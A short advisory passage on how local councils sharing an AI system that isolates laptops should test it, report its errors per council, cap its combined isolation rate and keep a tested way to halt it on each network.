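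At one isolation a week, the council would need nearly six years to complete the 300-case test alone. Twenty councils working at the same rate could complete it together in fifteen weeks, provided that their laptops run similar software. The centre should also report each council's mistakes separately, because the combined result is an average and may hide one council whose old housing program keeps setting off false alarms.

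Sharing also means that one wrong rule can affect every member at once. If the AI system may isolate two laptops an hour at each of twenty councils, it could still isolate forty an hour in total, so the centre also needs an overall cap. Each council should be able to halt the system on its own network without halting it for the others. The council should ask the centre for the telephone number to ring for a halt, and test it twice a year, at least once at night.
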